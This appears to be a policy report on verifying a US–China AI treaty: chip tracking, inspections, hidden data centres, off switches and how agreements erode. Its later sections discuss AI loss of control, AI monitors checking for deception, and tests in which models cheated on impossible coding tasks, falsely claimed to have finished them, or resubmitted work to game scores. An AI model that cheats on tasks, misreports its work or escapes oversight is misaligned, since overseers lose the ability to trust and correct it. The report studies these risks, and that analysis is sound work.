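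| What chips are doing | Resident inspectors, repeated jobs, power meters, network taps, secure chips | Large undeclared training runs | Disguised work | Inspectors now, secure chips in two to five years |
| Secret sites | Satellites, electricity data, spies, whistleblowers | Large data centres | Sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips | Usable now for large sites |
| Forbidden research | Interviews, job monitoring, auditors, whistleblowers | Large organised projects | Small, loyal teams | Usable now, effectiveness unknown |

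### Counting the chips

For chips that already exist, Scher and colleagues would require inspection of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would report their chips, and governments would compare the reports with sellers' records. Large data centres could stay where they are, while smaller clusters would move into shared facilities.

Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days, those above 100 within a hundred days, and the rest within two years. Their draft treaty gives states only 120 days to register all of them, so their own timetable would miss that deadline. The first-day target also assumes that governments will have found the largest clusters before the agreement begins.

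New chips are easier to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a data centre, and states could halt production wherever inspectors couldn't do this. China's growing chip industry makes tracking harder, but a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today.

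### Checking what the chips do

The simplest method is to keep inspectors on site. Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that physical access could often substitute for them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. The other three are technical. Chips could keep a protected record of what they had run, taps on the cables between chips could show whether the traffic matched what the owner had declared, and sensors such as power meters could measure how much computing the whole data centre had done.

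The power meters would be part of an audit. The owner declares every job, and inspectors repeat samples of the work on separate machines that both sides trust. If the results match, the inspectors add up the computing the declared jobs needed and compare it with the total implied by the meters. A gap suggests the owner also ran undeclared jobs.

The audit has to be very accurate, because an error of 1% in a data centre with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days using fast, low-precision arithmetic. The earlier estimate of a month assumed slower, more precise arithmetic. A cheat could try to hide the run by exaggerating how much computing a permitted job needed. Baker and colleagues list estimating how much computing a job needs when run efficiently as an unsolved problem,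 and they expect that states could get around all the technical layers until research improves them.

Secure chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. In a 2024 report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. Weaker versions might take only months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so they used the same range.

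Developers would then have to install the mechanisms in data centres. Producing new chips with the mechanisms built in might take four more years, though Scher and colleagues hope states could modify existing chips in one or two. The whole process would therefore take three to nine years, while the standoff might last three to six years.

#### Training a model and running one

Training a large model with 2025 methods requires much faster data exchange between chips than running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore connect chips with slow cables, so that people could use existing models but not train large new ones. This would stop working if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

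Checking what a finished model is used for is harder than checking how models are trained. Scher and colleagues think this mattered less in 2025, because models then did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence by themselves. If an agreement comes only after AI can automate much of AI research, inspectors will have to monitor the use of models as well as their training, which means looking at what users ask the models to do.

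This is a serious problem for a transition that relies on MAIM. MAIM's redline is fully autonomous recursion, so states could keep improving their AI until it was almost capable of that. By the time inspectors arrived, they would have to supervise the models that are hardest to supervise.

### Looking for secret sites

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that verification will fail first at finding hidden chips. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, so a data centre too small for satellites to detect reliably could still break the limit.

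Other records help, but they leave large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Of the 4.5 million chips it had not traced to a company, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could do much better. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even a small fraction of those chips would be enough for a secret project.

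If states could track every new chip, they would need to search thoroughly for old ones only once, when the agreement began. Hidden chips wear out, but better algorithms would make them more dangerous while they lasted. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 hidden H100s would need about 32 years to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. After three years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, the same chips could match that run's result in about fourteen months, or in about eight weeks if progress were 6x a year.

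Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring declared facilities than on hidden ones. Baker and colleagues limit their six layers to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. That was a sensible limit for frontier AI in 2025, but it is far above the 16 H100s in the draft treaty.

### Looking for forbidden research

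A research ban is harder to verify because a researcher may need little more than a laptop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms governments could use. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose permitted work resembles banned research. Inspectors might also find the results of secret research if a company used an unfamiliar method in a declared training run.

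Tracking the people who develop frontier AI is more practical than it sounds because there are so few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, probably only a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. Governments could track that many people, though not the 70,000 or so who attend the main AI conferences.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Suppose each member of a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of exposure within the year would be 99% for a project with 500 people and 18% for one with 20. Whistleblowers are therefore much more likely to expose a large secret project than a small group working on a better algorithm.

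### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published for MIRI in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states and would initially be the only members of its executive council. A technical body would run inspections and update the rules, but either country could veto its decisions.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, because nobody can recall published weights. A company training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could allow exceptions for work such as medical AI.

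States would also ban research into better general-purpose training, training outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Countries that refused to join would lose their supply of chips, which would give them a reason to accept inspectors.

A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the country concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. However, the executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country could treat the veto as evidence of cheating, but it would then be relying on its spies, much as it did in the standoff.

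The treaty would have no end date. A state could leave after twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START as perhaps the closest precedent. START ran for fifteen years with a possible extension of five, and a party could leave after six months' notice without giving up its missiles.

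Scher and colleagues believed the treaty would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it when it was written. They acknowledged that there was no political will for it, and sketched a gradual route that starts with declarations, warnings and shared information. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in 2026 resembles one of those early steps.

### Force as the last resort

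The draft treaty would keep the threat of sabotage. If a state had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could take "Protective Actions" such as cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres. Except in an emergency, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. Scher and colleagues write openly about force because they consider deterrence essential to the treaty and think it works better when everyone knows the rules.

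The rules would make the use of force more predictable than it is under MAIM. States would agree in advance what counted as a violation, and inspectors would provide much of the evidence. An attacker would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and could not use the threat from AI as an excuse to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

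That promise would be the hardest to keep. A country that had just lost a data centre to missiles might claim that the evidence was false or that the attack went too far. The executive council would review the attack only afterwards, and because it acts by consensus, it probably could not condemn an American or Chinese attack without the attacker's agreement.

The standoff would therefore continue within the treaty. The treaty would reduce mistakes and give states milder ways to respond, but if one state were determined to violate it, the others would still have to choose between using force and accepting the violation.

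### Designs for an off switch

A joint off switch could make that choice less severe. The draft treaty allows for chips that the executive council could disable remotely, and Scher and colleagues mention stronger designs in their notes. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. They could also require new chips to stop working unless several countries regularly renewed a licence. A third option is to put important data centres in other countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the treaty.

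States have to decide who may use any off switch. If China or the United States could act alone, either might turn off the other's AI at the start of a war over Taiwan. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, but if both countries had to agree, the violator could refuse.

Expiring licences partly solve this problem. The chips stop unless both countries agree to renew the licences, so a violator cannot keep them running by vetoing a shutdown. A country could still refuse renewal to gain an advantage, but the effect would be gradual and its rival could refuse in return. Licences might therefore suit two wary powers better than kill switches, as long as neither side could forge them.

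Both designs require secure hardware that does not exist yet, so they cannot be ready much sooner than the secure chips discussed above. They also have no effect on a secret stock of older chips. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest a cruder switch that is available now: if every declared chip is in a monitored building, inspectors can have the building's power cut off.

### How agreements weaken

Falling compute needs undermine an agreement as well as the standoff. If those needs fall threefold each year, inspectors would have to find clusters a third as large each year to maintain the same protection. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

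The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately for thirty days, after which both leading powers would have to agree to keep the change. The technical body would test newly trained models to find out how much capability a given amount of compute could produce. But states cannot keep lowering the limits forever. A cluster of 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in 73 days. States would then have to register even smaller clusters, although Scher and colleagues think those of fewer than 100 chips may already be hard to find.

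The ban on research is meant to slow this process. If a ban reduced progress from 3x to 1.7x a year, the illustrative project would take about thirteen years to become small enough to hide, instead of 6.3. At 1.1x, it would take more than seventy years. Nobody knows how effective such a ban would be. One major discovery could also undo years of delay. The Transformer reduced the compute needed by about 7.2x, which is roughly two years of progress at the usual rate.

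#### A pause in which compute keeps growing

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows that an agreement can weaken even if algorithms stop improving. In his model, two countries pause AI development while one is six months behind the other, but both keep installing chips and their compute doubles every six months. If the follower began cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it began two years later, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have far more compute to cheat with.

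In Gan's model, a country answers cheating by restarting its own development, so it has to discover the violation before the other catches up. If inspectors would discover a continuing violation at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of doing so within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating stops being worthwhile when

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*

where *ξ* measures how tempting it is to cheat. With the payoffs Gan assumes, *ξ* is 0.383, so the inspectors need a rate of about 0.032 a month at the start, which gives them a 32% chance of catching the violation in time.

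That would be enough to deter a government that weighed costs and benefits as Gan's model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If one success could be catastrophic, states would want a much better chance of detection. Reducing the cheat's chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for in Gan's example.

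As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, deterrence requires more monitoring, until the agreement is no longer worth keeping for its members. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 months if compute doubles every three months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement is still worth keeping at month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that a country that started cheating could not catch up before the pause ended. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it, cooperation is worth more to them and the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

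Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. He also assumes that briefly overtaking the leader is decisive, although in his simulation the original leader still reaches the most advanced AI first. But the basic mechanism is plausible and is a good argument for limiting chip production during a pause, which the MIRI draft would allow.

Mutual sabotage tends to keep rivals level, so a standoff might bring the United States and China into negotiations in a position that makes an agreement harder to keep. In Gan's model, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the main example's monitoring cost an agreement could not start. If the two countries are level in both capability and compute, an agreement could last 12.4 months when a cheat would need a twelve-month lead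 to gain a decisive advantage, but could not start if a six-month lead were enough.

### Two timelines

The two timelines below differ only in when governments start. Both assume verification technology takes three years to develop, negotiations take two and a half (as long as SALT I), and modifying and inspecting the chips takes one. They also assume algorithms improve 3x a year, so that the standoff fails after 6.3 years.

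| Step | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| Governments start developing verification | Year 0 | Year 2 |
| Serious negotiations begin | Year 1 | Year 3 |
| The technology is ready | Year 3 | Year 5 |
| States sign an agreement | Year 3.5 | Year 5.5 |
| Verification is in operation | Year 4.5 | Year 6.5 |
| The standoff fails | Year 6.3 | Year 6.3 |
| Result | 1.8 years to spare | About two months too late |

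In the second timeline, governments might wait two years simply because the standoff seemed to be working. Even within two months, a state could have a dangerous project running on a small hidden cluster. The two-year delay would also give states more time to accumulate secret chips before anyone began counting them.

If algorithms improved faster, at 6x a year, the standoff would last only 3.9 years. Even with the early start, verification would be ready more than seven months after the standoff ended.

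States could save time by signing an agreement before the best technology was ready. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors who could not verify how chips were being used would make sure that the owners switched them off. If negotiations ran from year 1 to year 3.5, governments might then need another hundred days to secure all clusters of more than 100 H100s. In that case, the agreement would be working with a few weeks to spare even at 6x a year. If negotiations began immediately, it would be working with about a year to spare.

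Under such an agreement, people would lose many useful AI services until verification improved enough for the chips to be turned back on. But states could stop without waiting for secure chips. The main weakness would still be hidden chips, since inspectors cannot switch off a data centre they have not found, and every year of delay gives states more time to build a hidden one.

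## What would have to follow an agreement for the danger to be over?

The acute risk period would not be over even if the United States and China signed an agreement, inspectors did their work well, and neither country feared that the other would use AI to overpower it. Researchers would remember how to build powerful AI, anyone could keep copies of published models, and the agreement would last only as long as governments wanted it. Barnett and Scher suggest that a halt would have to withstand changes of government better than the Iran nuclear deal did. The United States left that deal in 2018, three years after agreeing to it.

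Even if the United States and China no longer feared each other, both might rush to build superintelligence for the money, Barnett and Scher warn. They think that would probably be safer than an arms race, but the builders could still lose control of the AI.

The yearly risk from such a loss of control has three parts:

chance that someone builds superintelligence × chance that it escapes control × chance that nobody can contain it

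Settling the rivalry lowers the chance that someone builds superintelligence. It probably also lowers the chance that a system escapes, since people in less of a hurry take more care. But neither chance necessarily falls very far. Suppose an agreement leaves a 3% chance each year that someone builds superintelligence, and nobody could contain a system that escaped. The chance of an escape over fifty years is then about 14% if one in ten such systems would escape, and about 75% if nine in ten would.

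Experts disagree roughly that widely. Barnett and Scher expect an escape by default. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences. In that survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI could outperform people at every task. Most of the others presumably gave a lower chance.

People could also lose control without anyone building superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and armies that hand more and more decisions to AI because competitors who do so are faster, until nobody has the skills to take the decisions back. An agreement that permits ordinary AI would permit this too. Using an off switch would also do more damage every year, as more of the economy came to depend on the chips it would shut down.

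### How Barnett and Scher rate the alternatives

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project to build superintelligence | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, based mainly on a general description of each scenario, and both authors openly favour the halt. If they are right, moving from a standoff to a halt would reduce the risks of war and loss of control but not the risk of lock-in, because whoever enforces the halt has to control most of the world's computing power and might use that control to stay in charge.

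The low rating for loss of control also applies only while the halt lasts. Barnett and Scher's questions for future research include how to reach a world with no significant yearly risk of extinction.

### Four possible endings

| Ending | What it assumes | Time needed | Chief objection | Effect of a standoff beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow recursion under joint supervision | Supervisors can tell whether each new system is safe | Probably many years | One missed mistake could be final | Mostly helpful |
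| Halt while safety research matures | Researchers can solve alignment without building superintelligence | Years to centuries | Nobody knows how to tell when the work is finished | Helpful if short, harmful if long |
| Control by one state or coalition | The winner controls its AI and uses its power well | Perhaps a few years | It could cause a war or a permanent tyranny | Blocks a single state, may help a coalition |
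| Strong defences | Defence can beat attack for every dangerous technology | Unknown, with constant upkeep | Some weapons are much easier to make than to stop | Mixed |

#### A slow, supervised recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will eventually supervise a slow recursion together. They also think a full-speed recursion would probably end in a loss of control, and some of their reasons apply to a slow one too. Developers cannot rehearse the later stages without risking disaster, and if they lose control they cannot go back to a safer version.

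The proposed safeguards come in layers. Developers would limit the AI systems' hacking skills, cut the data centre off from the internet, use other AI systems to look for signs of deception, and have people review the work. Human review would take the most time. In the proposal's example, a recursion that made research ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into a year. If people checked every step, most of that gain would disappear.

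As an acceptable level of risk, they point to the limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton, who during the Manhattan Project would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. If a recursion passes through ten generations of AI and supervisors have a 2% chance of wrongly approving each one, the chance of at least one mistake is about 18%. To meet Compton's limit, the supervisors would have to reduce the chance of a mistake to about three in ten million per generation. Barnett and Scher think current methods cannot reliably tell an aligned system from a misaligned one.

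A standoff would probably help here, because neither country could easily start alone, both would have practice in watching each other, and each would keep some means of stopping the project if the supervisors disagreed. But a joint project would teach both countries how to build superintelligence, and either could then try to build it alone.

#### A halt lasting decades

Barnett and Scher would lift a halt once humanity had justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Until then, people could use narrow AI in fields such as medicine, and governments would permit more as their understanding improved. Researchers might also look for other ways to make humanity wiser or more capable, such as enhancing human intelligence.

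Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known safety problems. So after twenty years, governments might have no idea whether they were nearly finished. Scher and colleagues also concede that a halt would mean giving up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian rule.

A partial pause would provide much less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Neither pause would be long enough if alignment takes decades.

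A short standoff could prepare states for a halt, because they would learn to monitor each other and would already have a way to enforce the rules. But the halt would be harder to keep if the standoff lasted a long time, because AI might by then be close to automating AI research, and Scher and colleagues want development to stop before that point.

#### One state or coalition in control

A single state might end the race fastest by building superintelligence first and using it to stop everyone else. Barnett and Scher list seven ways this could fail, including war, misalignment, and the discovery that even superintelligence cannot overcome nuclear deterrence. If the state had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each failure, its chance of success would be only 21%. They think a narrower advantage, such as an economic lead from AI workers, might be less dangerous to pursue than superintelligence.

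A working standoff prevents any one state from taking control, but it may be less of an obstacle to a coalition. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would together decide what AI anyone else could train. A long halt would therefore also put a coalition in control, and its members might never give up their power.

#### Defences strong enough to tolerate dangerous AI

Supporters of "defensive acceleration", popularised by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, want to develop defences faster than attackers develop weapons. It would then be tolerable for other people to have AI, even if some of those people meant harm. Barnett and Scher doubt this would work in every field that matters. Threats do not deter a terrorist who is willing to die, so the defences have to stop the attack itself. If defences had a 99% chance of stopping each attack, there would still be a 63% chance that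 at least one of 100 attacks got through.

Some fields would be harder to defend than others. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers can update a web browser quickly, but power and water systems may run software with known flaws for years or decades. Biology would be harder still, because an engineered virus could spread long before anyone had a treatment. Barnett and Scher think companies that make DNA could reduce some of the risk at little cost by refusing suspicious orders.

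A misaligned superintelligence might also invent attacks nobody had prepared for. Barnett and Scher conclude that this ending requires alignment to be fairly easy as well.

A standoff would give people time to repair software and develop vaccines, with help from permitted AI. But good defences could also end the standoff, since a missile shield would weaken nuclear deterrence and better cybersecurity would make AI projects harder to sabotage.

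### If restraint ends suddenly

States may abandon restraint before they reach any of these endings. They could then use the chips and methods accumulated in the meantime to advance AI very quickly.

The table gives a rough idea of the possible jump if the largest training runs stay the same size for five years and then grow at once in proportion to the supply of chips. Where chip production continues, the supply doubles every year. On the estimates used earlier, progress before the restraint was about 15x a year (3x from better methods times 5x from larger training runs).

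| During the five years | Gain from methods | Gain from chips | Possible jump | Equivalent progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and chip production continue | 243x | 32x | About 7,800x | 3.3 years |
| Research slows to 1.7x a year, chip production continues | 14x | 32x | About 450x | 2.3 years |
| Research slows to 1.7x a year, chip production stops | 14x | None | 14x | 1 year |
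| Research slows to 1.1x a year, chip production stops | 1.6x | None | 1.6x | About 2 months |

MAIM by itself is closest to the top row because it doesn't restrict ordinary research or chip production. If it collapsed after five years, developers could attempt more than three years' worth of progress as soon as they had prepared the training runs. Rivals would have little time to respond, and safety researchers little time to study the new systems. If a strict halt on research and chip production collapsed, developers could make much less progress at once.

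Barnett and Scher give some reasons to expect a smaller jump. New ideas may become harder to find, and people who break the rules may lack computing power or know less than the leading laboratories. These reasons are more reassuring about a small group than about the American or Chinese government, which would already have the chips and the experts.

States that chose to end their restraint could raise the limits gradually and study each new group of models before allowing larger ones. They could not do this if the standoff ended in a war or a race.

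### What extra time buys for safety research

Nobody has paused AI development for several years and measured how much safer AI became, so the available evidence is about how quickly researchers can make progress on safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do one kind of safety research on their own.

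Five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They spent up to 48 hours per failure devising ways to train a small open model to behave better. They tested each method with about half an hour of training on one chip, shared the result and tried again.

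Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would therefore have closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved the result on every one.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved behaviour on a test they had not seen. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and the agents found something better on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans had one attempt and the agents' result was the best of about 150.

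In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about sixty hours, that version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This gives some hope that each generation of AI can help align the next, but the early version had already had some safety training, and Sonnet had been working to improve the early version's score on that same audit.

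If people can measure a failure well, a few days of automated work may reduce it considerably. The AI agents that do this work cost about $4 an hour each, so running a thousand of them all year would cost about $35 million, not counting the chips for their experiments. A long standoff would therefore add little to research on failures that people can measure well.

Extra time matters more when experiments are slow. Chen and colleagues warn that some serious failures may appear only after an AI system has worked by itself for days. If each test took three days, five agents would need three months to try 150 methods. Capability researchers often get quicker feedback, so safety research could fall behind unless someone slowed capability research.

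#### Research that nobody can mark

The results of much of the most important safety research cannot be reliably checked. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system was safe, even if the agents doing the research were not trying to deceive anyone. For example, somebody has to judge whether good behaviour in a laboratory predicts good behaviour in a system powerful enough to take over. Human reviewers may be wrong about this, and agents trained to satisfy them will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

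Current models sometimes cheat on tasks or falsely claim to have finished them. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Their agents were closely supervised and had tasks that could be completed, so the lower rate does not contradict the higher ones.

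More evidence may not help if it all shares the same weakness. Suppose a dangerous system has a 50% chance of passing each of ten safety tests. If the tests are independent, it will pass all ten about one time in a thousand. But if there is a 10% chance that all the tests share a false assumption that lets the system pass, it will pass all ten about one time in ten. Adding a hundred similar tests would barely change that. So five more years of automated research could make people much more confident that a system is safe, even if they are not much safer.

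Other sciences usually correct such mistakes in the end. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", but physicists abandoned the idea after later experiments and theory. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers may discover their mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. Extra time would help most if researchers used it to find independent kinds of evidence and better ways to check work that people cannot easily judge.

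#### Access to models and findings

A strict halt would still allow much of the research that Chen and colleagues did. Half an hour on one chip uses less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, under a ten-thousandth of the level at which the MIRI draft requires inspectors' approval, and people could keep using existing models as research assistants. But Chen and colleagues warn that some failures are too minor to notice in today's models and could become dangerous in more capable ones. The draft would not let researchers train those more capable models for study. Even a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would exceed the limit.

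A standoff would let researchers study more capable models, but it could make laboratories more secretive. A government that feared sabotage would have reason to hide its models' abilities, as well as failures that researchers in other countries needed to know about. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading each other's findings on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. That was a single run with software agents, so it is weak evidence about rival governments. The two countries could share safety findings and keep the rest secret, but a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful to an army.
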